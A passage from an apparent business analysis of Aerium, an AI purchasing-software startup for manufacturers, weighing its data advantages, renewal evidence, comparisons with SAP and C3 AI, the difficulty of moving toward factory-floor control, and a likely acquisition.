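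The data is less useful for winning new customers. Siemens can learn from thousands of similar motors, but a transformer manufacturer's price history is confidential and its part numbers mean nothing elsewhere. Aerium can carry general lessons between customers, such as how to read a certain mill's quotation form or recognize a placeholder date, but a competitor can learn the same lessons within a few installations.

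Renewals would therefore be more informative than new contracts. Customers renewing at full price after trying the free or cheap agent in their ERP system would be strong evidence that the joined data has value of its own. If they left once their records were clean, Aerium would have provided a useful one-time data cleanup. It would also help to know whether customers that started with purchasing later added other tasks without much extra engineering.

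### Could it reach the shop floor?

Aerium can become important to its customers without making controllers. SAP became one of the world's largest software companies at level 4. Five former IBM employees founded it in 1972 and wrote their first programs at a customer's nylon factory in Germany, owned by Imperial Chemical Industries. They then turned that work into a standard product for other firms. Aerium's plan is much closer to this than to anything in the history of Siemens.

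SAP is famous because it succeeded, unlike many companies that started in a similar way. C3 AI, an American company founded in 2009, sells AI software to energy and industrial firms. It had well-known customers and far more money than Aerium, enough to keep trying for years, yet by 2025 it had not reported an annual profit.

If Aerium wants to move toward the machines, level 3 is the obvious next step. Its software could read production data and recommend, for example, drying a different set of coils on Thursday because the bushings for that day's job are late. A supervisor could check the advice, and a mistake would usually waste hours rather than injure someone. The incumbents already sell software at this level, so Aerium would have to connect to their products or persuade customers to replace them.

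Moving from there to level 2 would be much harder. Aerium would need engineers who understand machinery, insurance for physical damage, and a way to keep the factory running if its connection failed. Partnering with a controller manufacturer would be cheaper than developing its own equipment, but the partner would keep the part of the business that customers find hardest to replace. If Aerium announced that its software schedules production across a whole plant, the comparison with Siemens would be somewhat more convincing. More purchasing customers would make Aerium a better business but would not bring it closer to controlling machines.

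Given the incumbents' record of acquisitions, Aerium is more likely to be bought than to become a second Siemens. If it attracts a few dozen loyal customers, one of the three companies, or an ERP vendor, may find it quicker to buy the product than to copy it. Such a sale could repay the July investors several times over, and would make Aerium a small part of the buyer's operating layer.
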